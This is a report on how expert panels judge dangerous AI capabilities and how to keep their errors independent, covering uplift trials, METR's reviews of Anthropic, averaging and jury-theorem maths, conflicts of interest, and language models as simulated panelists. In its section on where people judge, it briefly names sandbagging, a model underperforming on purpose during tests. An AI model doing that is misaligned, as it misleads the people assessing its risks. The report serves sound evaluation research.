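# Keeping Expert Judgments Independent in Dangerous Capability Assessments

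## What expert panels decide about dangerous capabilities

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what general-purpose systems can do when it comes out. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a handful of other companies build them, and part of the job is finding out whether a new one could help somebody do grave harm. The result of that inquiry is a dangerous capability assessment: a judgment, based on tests and other evidence, of whether an AI model can do or assist something gravely harmful. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, names the usual subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and AI research that a model carries out autonomously. (The Forum is an industry body, and it is mostly describing its own members' practice.)

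Developers tie these assessments to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a novel weapon. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a capability threshold by a model's capabilities together with adequate mitigations, but notes that other people mean the capabilities alone. Defining it by capabilities alone suits a panel better because it separates what a model can do from what to do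 about it.

Uplift is how much access to a model raises a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. If 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure using internet searches, and 25 of another 100 complete it when they also have the model, the measured uplift is 15 percentage points. The procedure in such a trial is a harmless stand-in for part of an attack, so someone still has to judge what the result implies about a real attack.

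Experts are involved because of this gap between a test and the danger it stands for. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three common kinds of assessment, and the gap takes a different form in each. In a relative assessment, the developer compares a new model with an older one that it already considers safe, so any mistake in the old verdict carries over to the new one. In a bottleneck assessment, domain experts identify the step that holds attackers back, such as hands-on laboratory skill, and the developer tests whether the model removes it. If the experts picked the wrong step, the result can mislead even when the test is run perfectly. A threat simulation comes closest to the danger, because people attempt a long stretch of the harmful task with and without the model, but it takes the most time and expert labour.

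### Where people judge

People use judgment to grade test outputs, estimate real-world risk from the results, decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and review the developer's conclusion from outside.

Marking a multiple-choice benchmark is mechanical and doesn't need a panel. But someone who knows the work has to read a novice's written plan for a laboratory procedure and decide whether it would have succeeded. Graders in uplift trials do this for each participant. Low scores also need interpreting, because a model may lack the skill, may have refused the question, or may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

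Translating results into risk is harder. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that companies set thresholds for capabilities, which are the source of the risk, without measuring the risk itself. They propose splitting a scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate one at a time. For a cyberattack, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each tactic succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They set a baseline for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then use the IDEA protocol, a form of structured discussion, to estimate how each quantity would change if a model reached a given score on a benchmark. Each expert gives a most likely value with a range around it, and a simulation combines the answers into a distribution of yearly damage.

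Splitting the estimate into separate factors lets a reader see where two experts disagree. But the factors are multiplied together, so if a panel overestimates each of four factors by a quarter, the final figure is about 2.4 times the correct value, even though no single answer looked outlandish. Murray and colleagues turn to experts because data on harm from AI are scarce. For the same reason, it may be years before anyone can check the experts' answers against events.

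Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold means turning an uncertain estimate into a yes or a no. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November it reached the same verdict on CB-2 for the successor, Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that verdict but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it arrived. In its summary of the September finding, Anthropic wrote only "we judge". It did not name the judges, give a probability, or mention whether anyone inside the company disagreed. "Some uncertainty" could describe a group in which everyone put the chance of CB-2 at 20 percent, or one in which most members put it near zero and one put it at 80 percent, though the two groups ought to prompt different next steps.

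Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the company had changed its threshold for novel weapons from whether a model could "significantly help" to whether it could "functionally substitute" for an expert. Murray and colleagues complain that predictions built on words like "significantly" are very hard to prove wrong. The new wording is better in that respect because it at least names something to compare the model with, but the threshold may also be harder to meet. Two experts with identical beliefs about a model could vote differently under the old and new wordings, so votes from before and after the change should not be treated as one series.

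Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a standing internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

### Review from outside

The fourth point has the most revealing public record, mostly from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its largest review of this kind so far dealt with AI research. The worry is that a model that helps build its successors faster also leaves people less time to check them.

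Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment that took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees a little over eleven weeks, from mid-August to the end of October 2026. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wrote that 1.3 times or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising.

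Much of this was judgment, despite the amount of data available. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Choosing "about twice" from that range required judgment. METR also estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI, a figure it described as a guess.

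The number the public received is an expert panel's estimate. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that "most" of the team held the central view and that the team was not unanimous. That is more than many panels disclose, but it leaves out how far the dissenters were from the central view and on which side. Bot Mutiny's account of METR's process covers the interviews, the data and the conflicts of interest, but doesn't mention members writing down private estimates before they talked. If they did not, the size of the majority is hard to interpret, because some members may have adopted their colleagues' view. This matters more here because outsiders cannot redo the team's reasoning and must rely mostly on its judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the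 team had found most informative.

METR published a second document the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about a report Anthropic had issued in August. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but disagreed about the threshold, finding it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning line. Their estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research were close. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two, said it was more likely too high than too low, and acknowledged that the true figure might still exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators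 implied a factor of 1.97.

A figure of 1.97 with wide uncertainty is, for practical purposes, two, so the public sentence reported a near coin-flip as "not yet". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not describing her own investigation, gave a third reading. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her as saying that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. Individual judgments like this are rarely on the public record, but she formed hers after reading her colleagues' conclusions.

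Most outside reviews are much thinner than the autumn investigation. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the company's check. A year earlier, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied drafts of both its report and its own internal review. Having both helps a reviewer find weak points quickly, but it also means the reviewer sees two fully formed opinions before reaching their own.

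Reviewers who read the developer's answer first can still disagree with it. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the same research risks and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR criticized, among other things, a survey in which Anthropic asked its own staff about their use of the model, itself a small exercise in expert judgment. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

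Whether an outside review happens can depend on the developer's own arrangements. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in who sits on the company's board, may request an external review of the company's risk report. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report, and said that in its place he would do so next time. European law leaves less of that choice to the company. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts, independent of AI providers, who can alert the European Commission's AI Office when they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a risk across the Union.

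### Three meanings of independence

"Independent" means at least three things in this field, and a panel can have one without the others.

Procedural independence means that each judge forms and records a judgment without seeing the others' judgments. Judges can easily lose it by accident. Brinsa describes informal polls at Anthropic in which staff used emoji reactions on the messaging service Slack to report how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The average answer was about 12 times. Everyone on Slack can see earlier reactions, so a late voter whose private estimate was three times would have seen colleagues' answers before choosing. METR rightly treated the result as very loose evidence. An outside reviewer who reads the developer's conclusion before forming a view loses independence in the same way.

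Judges who work separately can still make correlated errors, which are mistakes they tend to make together and which averaging therefore does not remove. Six biologists in separate rooms have complete procedural independence. But if all six learned in graduate school that amateurs are stopped by a lack of hands-on skill, and that no text can teach it, they will all give low estimates of uplift. If that belief is wrong, they will all err in the same direction. A belief that panel members held in common before they saw the evidence is a shared prior. Shared evidence has the same effect. Even if Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had written three separate reviews without conferring, a fact missing from Anthropic's report would have been missing from all three.

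Independence usually means freedom from the developer's interests. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that its readiness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies separate the people who assess a model from those who develop it. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set and evaluated, and that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below the thresholds.

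From here on, this report deals with procedural independence and uncorrelated errors, so a tie to the developer matters as one cause of shared error. If one member of a panel of ten hopes for a contract, the other nine dilute any effect on the estimate. But if all ten depend on the same company for access to its models, their errors are probably in the same direction, and adding an eleventh member in the same position does not correct them.

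### Why averaging helps

The case for keeping judgments apart rests on a short piece of algebra. For any set of numerical estimates of a quantity with a true value,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates.

If three panel members estimate uplift at 20, 40 and 60 percentage points and the true value is 30, their errors are −10, +10 and +30. The average of their squared errors is (100 + 100 + 900) / 3 = 366.7. The panel's average estimate is 40. The individual estimates differ from it by 20, 0 and 20, so their variance is (400 + 0 + 400) / 3 = 266.7. The average estimate is off by 10, and its squared error, 100, equals the average squared error minus the variance (366.7 − 266.7).

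The proof splits each member's error into the member's difference from the panel average and the panel average's difference from the truth. Squaring the sum of these two parts and averaging over the members eliminates the cross term, because differences from an average add up to zero. The panel average's squared error therefore equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, measured as the variance of their answers, so it can never exceed the members' average squared error. This holds even if the judges are biased, incompetent or influenced by one another. The panel average need not beat the best member. Here the people who answered 20 and 40 were each as close as the panel was, but nobody could have known beforehand which members those would be.

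What independence contributes becomes visible when the estimates change and the truth stays at 30.

| Panel | Estimates | Average | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judgments | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 366.7 | 266.7 | 100 |
| After members drift towards the middle | 35, 40, 45 | 40 | 116.7 | 16.7 | 100 |
| With a shared error of +20 | 40, 60, 80 | 60 | 1,166.7 | 266.7 | 900 |

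When members merely drift towards one another, their individual estimates get closer to the truth on average, but the panel's average does not improve. The panel only looks more certain, and a reader who sees 35, 40 and 45 will trust the 40 far more than it deserves. Talking can still help if it carries information. If the member at 60 learns of a mistake and moves to 40 while the others stay put, the average falls to 33.3 and its squared error to 11.1. An outsider who sees only the narrower spread cannot tell which of these happened.

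The shared error is worse because it doesn't change the spread of the estimates. The variance is 266.7 with or without it, but the squared error of the average is nine times as large with it. Choosing the members comes before choosing the procedure, because keeping members in separate rooms doesn't reduce an error they already share.

Thresholds add a complication because the panel must finally answer yes or no. If the threshold in this example were 35 points, the first panel would wrongly vote two to one that the model had crossed it. The tally would also not show that one of the two majority estimates was 5 points over the threshold and the other 25. Squared error treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad, but someone guarding against a biological weapon may not see them that way. That is a reason to collect the numbers first and decide separately how cautious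 to be.

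## Choosing members whose errors differ

Putting members in separate rooms does not remove errors they already share, so an organiser needs to know where such errors come from before inviting anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to assume that votes are statistically independent whenever no vote affects another. If the same thing has influenced two members' judgments, their errors will tend to coincide, even if that influence has nothing to do with the question, like the noise and heat the entry mentions.

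On a panel about dangerous capabilities, many of these common causes are easy to predict. Shared training is one, as in the example of the six biologists. People who work for the same company use the same models and hear the same opinions about them. The briefing pack is often the developer's own account of its tests, so if the model underperformed on purpose, the pack misleads everyone who reads it. A well-known forecast gives members the same starting number before questioning begins.

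Recruitment can narrow a panel further. For an OECD project in which computer scientists rated what AI could do, Baret, Révai and colleagues listed some 170 experts from 19 countries, but 119 of the names came from the 10 to 15 experts who already worked with the project. About 11 percent of the recommended experts completed the survey, against about 10 percent of those whom the staff had found themselves, for instance on laboratory web pages and conference attendee lists. The second figure is based on only five people, but it suggests that organisers who look beyond the members' acquaintances lose few responses and mainly spend more staff time.

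### The effective number of judges

A short derivation shows how much shared error costs. Suppose that n judges are equally good. Over many questions of the same kind, each judge's error averages zero and has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The error of the panel's average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of that sum contains n individual variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², one for each ordered pair of judges. Dividing by n² gives

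variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

The average of m fully independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges, which is the number of fully independent judges whose average would be as precise as that of the actual panel:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For ten judges with a correlation of 0.3, this is 10 / 3.7, or 2.7. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than 3.3 independent judges. This is because the variance of the panel's average is σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]. Adding judges shrinks the second term, which comes from their individual mistakes, but leaves the shared part, rσ², unchanged.

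| Panel members | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Five people whose errors correlate at 0.1 are more useful than any number whose errors correlate at 0.3. An organiser with a fixed budget should therefore usually spend it on finding a different sort of person before enlarging the panel.

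*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives the general result that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. It models the sources' estimation errors with a joint distribution, with special attention to the normal case, and describes the upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low".

The 0.3 is only an illustration. Measuring r requires a set of questions with known answers, and a new panel on AI risk rarely has one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to people's judgments of how short passages of text relate to one another. Ten annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 (nine AI models were equivalent to only about 2.2). But Kohli took the majority view of 100 annotators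 as the right answer, so any mistake that most of them made counted as correct. Errors could easily be more correlated among experts who share a profession and are judging a question whose answer doesn't depend on what people think.

The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. If a panel leans the same way every time, it has a constant bias that the effective number does not measure.

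### What correlation does to a majority vote

Panels that vote face a similar limit. The Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to groups that decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, the group's chance of being right rises toward certainty as it grows.

In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) modeled a group whose members all judge the same body of evidence, which they argue is the situation of many expert panels. They call evidence misleading if even an ideal reader of it would reach the wrong answer. Adding members raises the majority's accuracy only toward the probability that the evidence is not misleading. For example, if each member reads the evidence as an ideal reader would 70 percent of the time, and the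 evidence misleads 15 percent of the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 85 percent as the group grows.

| Members voting | Independent members, each right 70% of the time | Members who share evidence that misleads 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 64% |
| 9 | 90% | 78% |
| 25 | 98% | 84% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | Nearly 85% |

When the evidence is misleading, competent readers tend to be misled by it, so a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. A panel of twenty-five such readers would be wrong in 98 percent of those cases, probably by a wide margin. A lopsided vote after a single briefing is therefore good evidence of which verdict the briefing favors, but weaker evidence of what the model can do.

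Choosing different people won't make their errors differ unless some of them also see different evidence. For example, one member could test the model directly while another works from an uplift trial that the developer didn't run. This requires access and time, and each member will miss things that another saw, so the panel needs a chance to pool its findings later.

Negative correlation, where one member tends to be right when another is wrong, can also help. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Ladha's 1992 work with showing that negative dependence between groups can raise a majority's accuracy even when some voters are poorly informed, while strong positive correlation can keep that accuracy from approaching certainty. The same paper notes that patterns of dependence with identical pairwise correlations can produce very different majority accuracies. The effective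 number of judges is exact when equally good judges' estimates are averaged, but only a rough guide when they vote.

### Two panels that erred together

The clearest evidence that experts can share a mistaken prior about AI is a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, summarised in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI models reached various levels of ability. One level was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected models to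 reach this level only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts were fairly varied by the usual standards. They included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, people who had attended AI-biosecurity workshops, and think-tank researchers. Of the 46, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But nearly all of that variety was within biology and biosecurity, and the question was largely about how fast AI improves. The superforecasters came from outside those fields and made the same mistake, so adding generalists would not have corrected the panel's error. It isn't clear what the two groups had in common. Perhaps both extrapolated from the weaker models they had used.

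The survey's design limited the damage. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent, but at 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. A panel asked only for the overall risk would have answered 0.3 percent, and nobody could have seen that the figure depended on a belief about timing that would soon prove wrong. An organiser who asks separately when an ability will arrive and what it would change can replace whichever answer turns out to be wrong.

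A model can match virologists on a written test without being able to help a novice in the laboratory. The institute's next panel, which reported in 2026, forecast how much models would help novices there, and it erred in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts of a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had language models from the summer of 2025. Forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

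| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial cannot rule out a modest uplift. The median forecast for the group with models would have meant about 21 successes, far more than either group had. The 30 biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists, so all three sets of forecasters overestimated how well novices with models would do. Recruiting more forecasters from any of the three would have left much of the error in place.

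The virologists seem to have misjudged beginners more than they misjudged the models. Their median forecast for novices without any AI was more than four times too high, but their medians with and without AI differed by 10 points, close to the superforecasters' 8. The biologists imagined earlier, who all believed that amateurs lack the hands-on skill, would have done rather well here. With only 17 virologists the comparison is noisy, although the ranking of the three groups held in more than three-quarters of Parry and colleagues' resampled data sets.

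Raising every estimate because the 2025 survey found that experts underrate AI would have made the second panel's forecasts worse. Experts' shared priors differ from question to question, so no standard correction removes them.

The median forecast for the yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak was also 0.3 percent in both panels, though their definitions differed slightly. This agreement is weak confirmation because the same institute ran both surveys, and any member of the second panel who had read about the first already had a number in mind. Forecasts also varied widely within the second panel, where the middle half ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a two-hundredfold difference.

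### Members with a tie to one company

Financial interests can push several members' errors in the same direction, and an organiser can at least ask about them. The most extensive evidence concerns the outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve drugs. Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) examined the votes and reported interests of 1,379 committee members. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), a summary from the Milbank Quarterly, which published the study, reports that it covered almost 16,000 votes from about 380 meetings over 15 years.

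Members with a financial interest only in the sponsor, the company whose product was under review, voted in its favour more often than members with no ties. Those who also had ties to the sponsor's competitors seemed to vote much like members with no ties. Members who owned part of the sponsor, sat on its advisory board or were paid to speak for it had higher odds of voting in its favour if they had that kind of tie to the sponsor alone. But members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to favour the sponsor than members with no ties.

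These are voting records, not an experiment, so they don't show what caused what. A company may invite people who already think well of its products, and experts whom several companies want may be less dependent on any one of them. Two earlier and smaller studies had found no significant relationship, which Pham-Kanter attributes to their having less data. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported on later research that found little practical effect on the outcomes of votes. Both findings can be true because, at the median, about 13 percent of the people at a meeting had a reported conflict, and one member in eight who leans towards the sponsor will seldom change a majority.

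That reassurance does not apply to an AI panel if most of its members depend on one company for access to its models. The finding about multiple ties may not apply well either. A drug company often gains when a committee rejects a competitor's product, but an AI developer whose rival's model is judged to cross a capability threshold may expect the same strict reading for its own next model. Consulting for three developers could therefore strengthen a member's lean towards leniency, whereas the drug evidence would predict that the ties cancel out. No one should treat several industry ties as a sign of neutrality without checking which verdict each company would prefer.

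Excluding everyone with an industry tie can also deprive a panel of expertise. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) points out that industry ties may go along with expertise, and tries to estimate each FDA adviser's skill separately from the bias associated with the tie. For an AI panel, the people who have worked with a developer's strongest models may be the only ones who know what those models can do. Disclosing ties and limiting how many members depend on any one company seem better than a ban.

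Lay members do not solve the problem either, because they can also have ties to industry. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 FDA advisory meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11 percent the group took money from the sponsor of the product under review. Often nobody disclosed the affiliation at the meeting. The study did not test whether these ties changed votes. Still, anyone who invites a member of an AI policy charity to balance industry members should ask who funds the charity.

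### Deciding whom to add

A panel on biological uplift needs people who know what the dangerous procedure requires, people who know current models, and people who know how beginners behave in a laboratory. A virology professor may know less about beginners than the technician who trains new staff. Baret and colleagues found a similar problem among computer scientists. The raters relied on whichever benchmarks they happened to know, so a language specialist who had missed progress in computer vision could rate AI too low on questions with pictures.

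Two people from the same discipline can also make independent errors if they use different methods. Someone who starts from the historical frequency of biological attacks is prone to different mistakes from someone who starts with laboratory trials. Superforecasters are useful for that reason. They made the closest forecasts on the wet-lab trial, although they, like everyone else, failed to anticipate o3's arrival.

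Recruiting members from different employers is hard. Baret and colleagues found that computer scientists in industry often felt uncomfortable taking part because they were bound by business secrecy. A panel of whoever agrees to join will therefore tend to have too few people who have seen the newest systems. Payment helps recruit busy people. More than half of the experienced scientists offered €800 completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered co-authorship. However, each group had only 11 people, and industry experts may want more than €800.

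Past positions on AI risk deserve the same attention. Before sending the briefing, an organiser can ask each candidate for a few dated predictions, such as when a model will pass a named test. If every candidate's answers fall on the same side of the published forecasts, the candidates share a prior, and it is worth looking for someone with reasons to disagree. The shared prior may be correct, though, in which case adding a dissenter makes the panel's average less accurate.

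How much worse can an outsider be before the panel is better off without them? Take the ten members from before, whose errors correlate at 0.3, and add an eleventh with equal weight. Let k be the standard deviation of the newcomer's errors as a multiple of the others', and let s be the correlation between the newcomer's errors and those of each existing member. If the original members each have an error variance of 1, the variance of their average is 0.37. With the newcomer it becomes

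(100 × 0.37 + k² + 20sk) / 121.

This is below 0.37, and the newcomer improves the estimate, as long as k² + 20sk is less than 7.77.

| Correlation with the existing members (s) | Largest error at which the newcomer still helps (k) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 times the others' |
| 0.1 | 2.0 times |
| 0.2 | 1.4 times |
| 0.3 | 1.1 times |

An outsider whose errors are unrelated to the panel's can improve its combined estimate even if they are far less accurate than the specialists. Adding an equally accurate outsider to a panel of ten raises the effective number of judges from 2.7 to 3.2, an increase that would otherwise take about forty more members like the original ten. The acceptable gap in accuracy shrinks quickly, though, if the outsider has read the same forecasts and talks to the same people, and it is also smaller on a small panel. With three original members, a newcomer with unrelated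 errors helps only if their typical error is less than 1.9 times the others'. The panel could also give less weight to a member whose accuracy is in doubt, but this requires a record of past performance.

Less accurate members can do more harm on a panel that votes than on one that averages estimates, because a vote counts the same however weak the reasons for it. Three independent members who are each right 90 percent of the time produce a correct majority 97.2 percent of the time. Adding two more independent members who are each right 60 percent of the time lowers that to 94.3 percent. The new members would each have to be right at least 75 percent of the time to avoid lowering the majority's accuracy. This is a reason to include less accurate people on panels that average estimates and to be more selective on panels that vote.

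An organiser will seldom know k or s when sending out invitations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any proxy for competence might mislead. In the wet-lab trial, choosing forecasters for their knowledge of virology would have filled the panel with the group whose forecasts were furthest off.

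## Deciding whether AI models may sit on the panel

An organiser who can't recruit enough people, or can't wait for them, may consider giving some seats to language models. In a Delphi study, people make separate, anonymous estimates over repeated rounds, with summarised feedback in between. This typically takes three to four months, and specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A panel of models finishes in minutes. Researchers also use models to grade answers that would otherwise take up an expert's day. A model's accuracy matters in both jobs, as does how far its errors coincide with those of the other judges.

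### How a simulated panel works

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran the whole procedure without people. They gave a language model five personas, short descriptions of invented experts such as a malware analyst from an antivirus laboratory or a compliance officer. For each persona, the model received the same evidence and wrote an estimate with reasons, without seeing the other personas' answers. Another session acted as mediator and summarised the range of estimates and the arguments on each side, without saying who held which view. The model then revised each persona's estimate, and the mean of the final estimates was the panel's answer.

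Nobody can yet check an estimate of how much AI will help ransomware gangs, so Lorenz and Fritz first tried questions with known answers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI system's success rate, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' results and a description of each system. In the paper's latest version, the estimates correlate with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. An earlier version reported 0.87 to 0.95, so citations need to specify the version. Memory of published scores doesn't seem to explain these results, because OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was off by an average of 18.9 percentage points when asked for scores on one benchmark, Cybench, without any context, compared with 4.5 in the full procedure.

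When the researchers withheld the names and descriptions of the benchmark and the tested systems, the correlation on Cybench fell to around zero. It was still between 0.5 and 0.7 on CyberGym and about 0.82 on BountyBench, where the panel could work from each system's results on other kinds of task. Some of the drop on Cybench was unavoidable, because the panel had only a single column of anonymous percentages to work from. But the drop also suggests that the panel's accuracy came partly from what it already knew about the named systems. In one rationale, a persona put GPT-4o at about 30 percent because it ranked that model below some named systems and above another. The panelists would have no such knowledge of a frontier model awaiting assessment, because their training ended before it came out, and the only description of it may be the developer's own.

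The comparison with people is also weaker than it first looks. Lorenz and Fritz asked their model panels the cyberattack questions that Murray and colleagues had asked two human panels. GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5.0 points from those of one human panel, while the two human panels were 16.6 points apart. But GPT-5.1 must then have been at least 11.6 points from the other panel, and nobody knows which panel was right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from the first panel. In a second study, about ransomware, the models stayed near the human medians when a known baseline was close by but moved away from them as the questions required more extrapolation, which most questions in dangerous capability assessments do. For the most capable AI in the scenario, the median human expert expected 30 attackers, GPT-5.1 expected 27, and Opus 4.1 expected 175.

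### What counts as one judge

The ransomware study also let Lorenz and Fritz compare two sources of disagreement, the persona and the model underneath it.

| Average difference between estimates | Before mediation | After mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas on the same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| The same persona on different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

One round of feedback removed about four-fifths of the disagreement between personas but less than a tenth of the disagreement between models. On the questions from Murray and colleagues, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas changed the panel's average by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

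Independence therefore depends more on the base model than on the persona. Ten personas spread over two models are more like two independent judges than ten. They may even count as fewer than two, because the table measures disagreement, not error, and two models can differ by 5 points while both are 20 points too high.

Something like that happened with a badly worded question about ransoms. The briefing gave the average ransom among victims who pay ($550,000) and the share of victims who pay (30 percent). The human experts took the question to be about victims who pay. Four of the five personas on each model instead started from the product of the two numbers, about $165,000, so models from two different companies misread the question at the same rate. The fifth Opus persona read it as the humans did and answered $575,000. The mediator then reported a mean of $254,000 and mentioned that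 one expert was notably higher. That persona called itself an outlier and lowered its answer to $275,000. The dissenting GPT-5.1 persona kept its figure and explained that the others were probably answering a different question.

Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread of first-round estimates and the disagreement between base models are better signs of uncertainty than the spread of final estimates. Exchanging arguments may still make models more accurate if the models differ. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested groups of three on 202 forecasting questions and found that sharing forecasts and reasoning helped groups of different models but not groups of copies of the same model. Deliberation also helped in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), where models estimated the number of plastic disks in a photographed jar, but counting disks leaves less room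 for models to misread the question in the same way.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Choosing AI panelists from different companies does less than one might hope to keep their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. After adjustment for accuracy and other features, sharing a developer added only about 2 points of agreement on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

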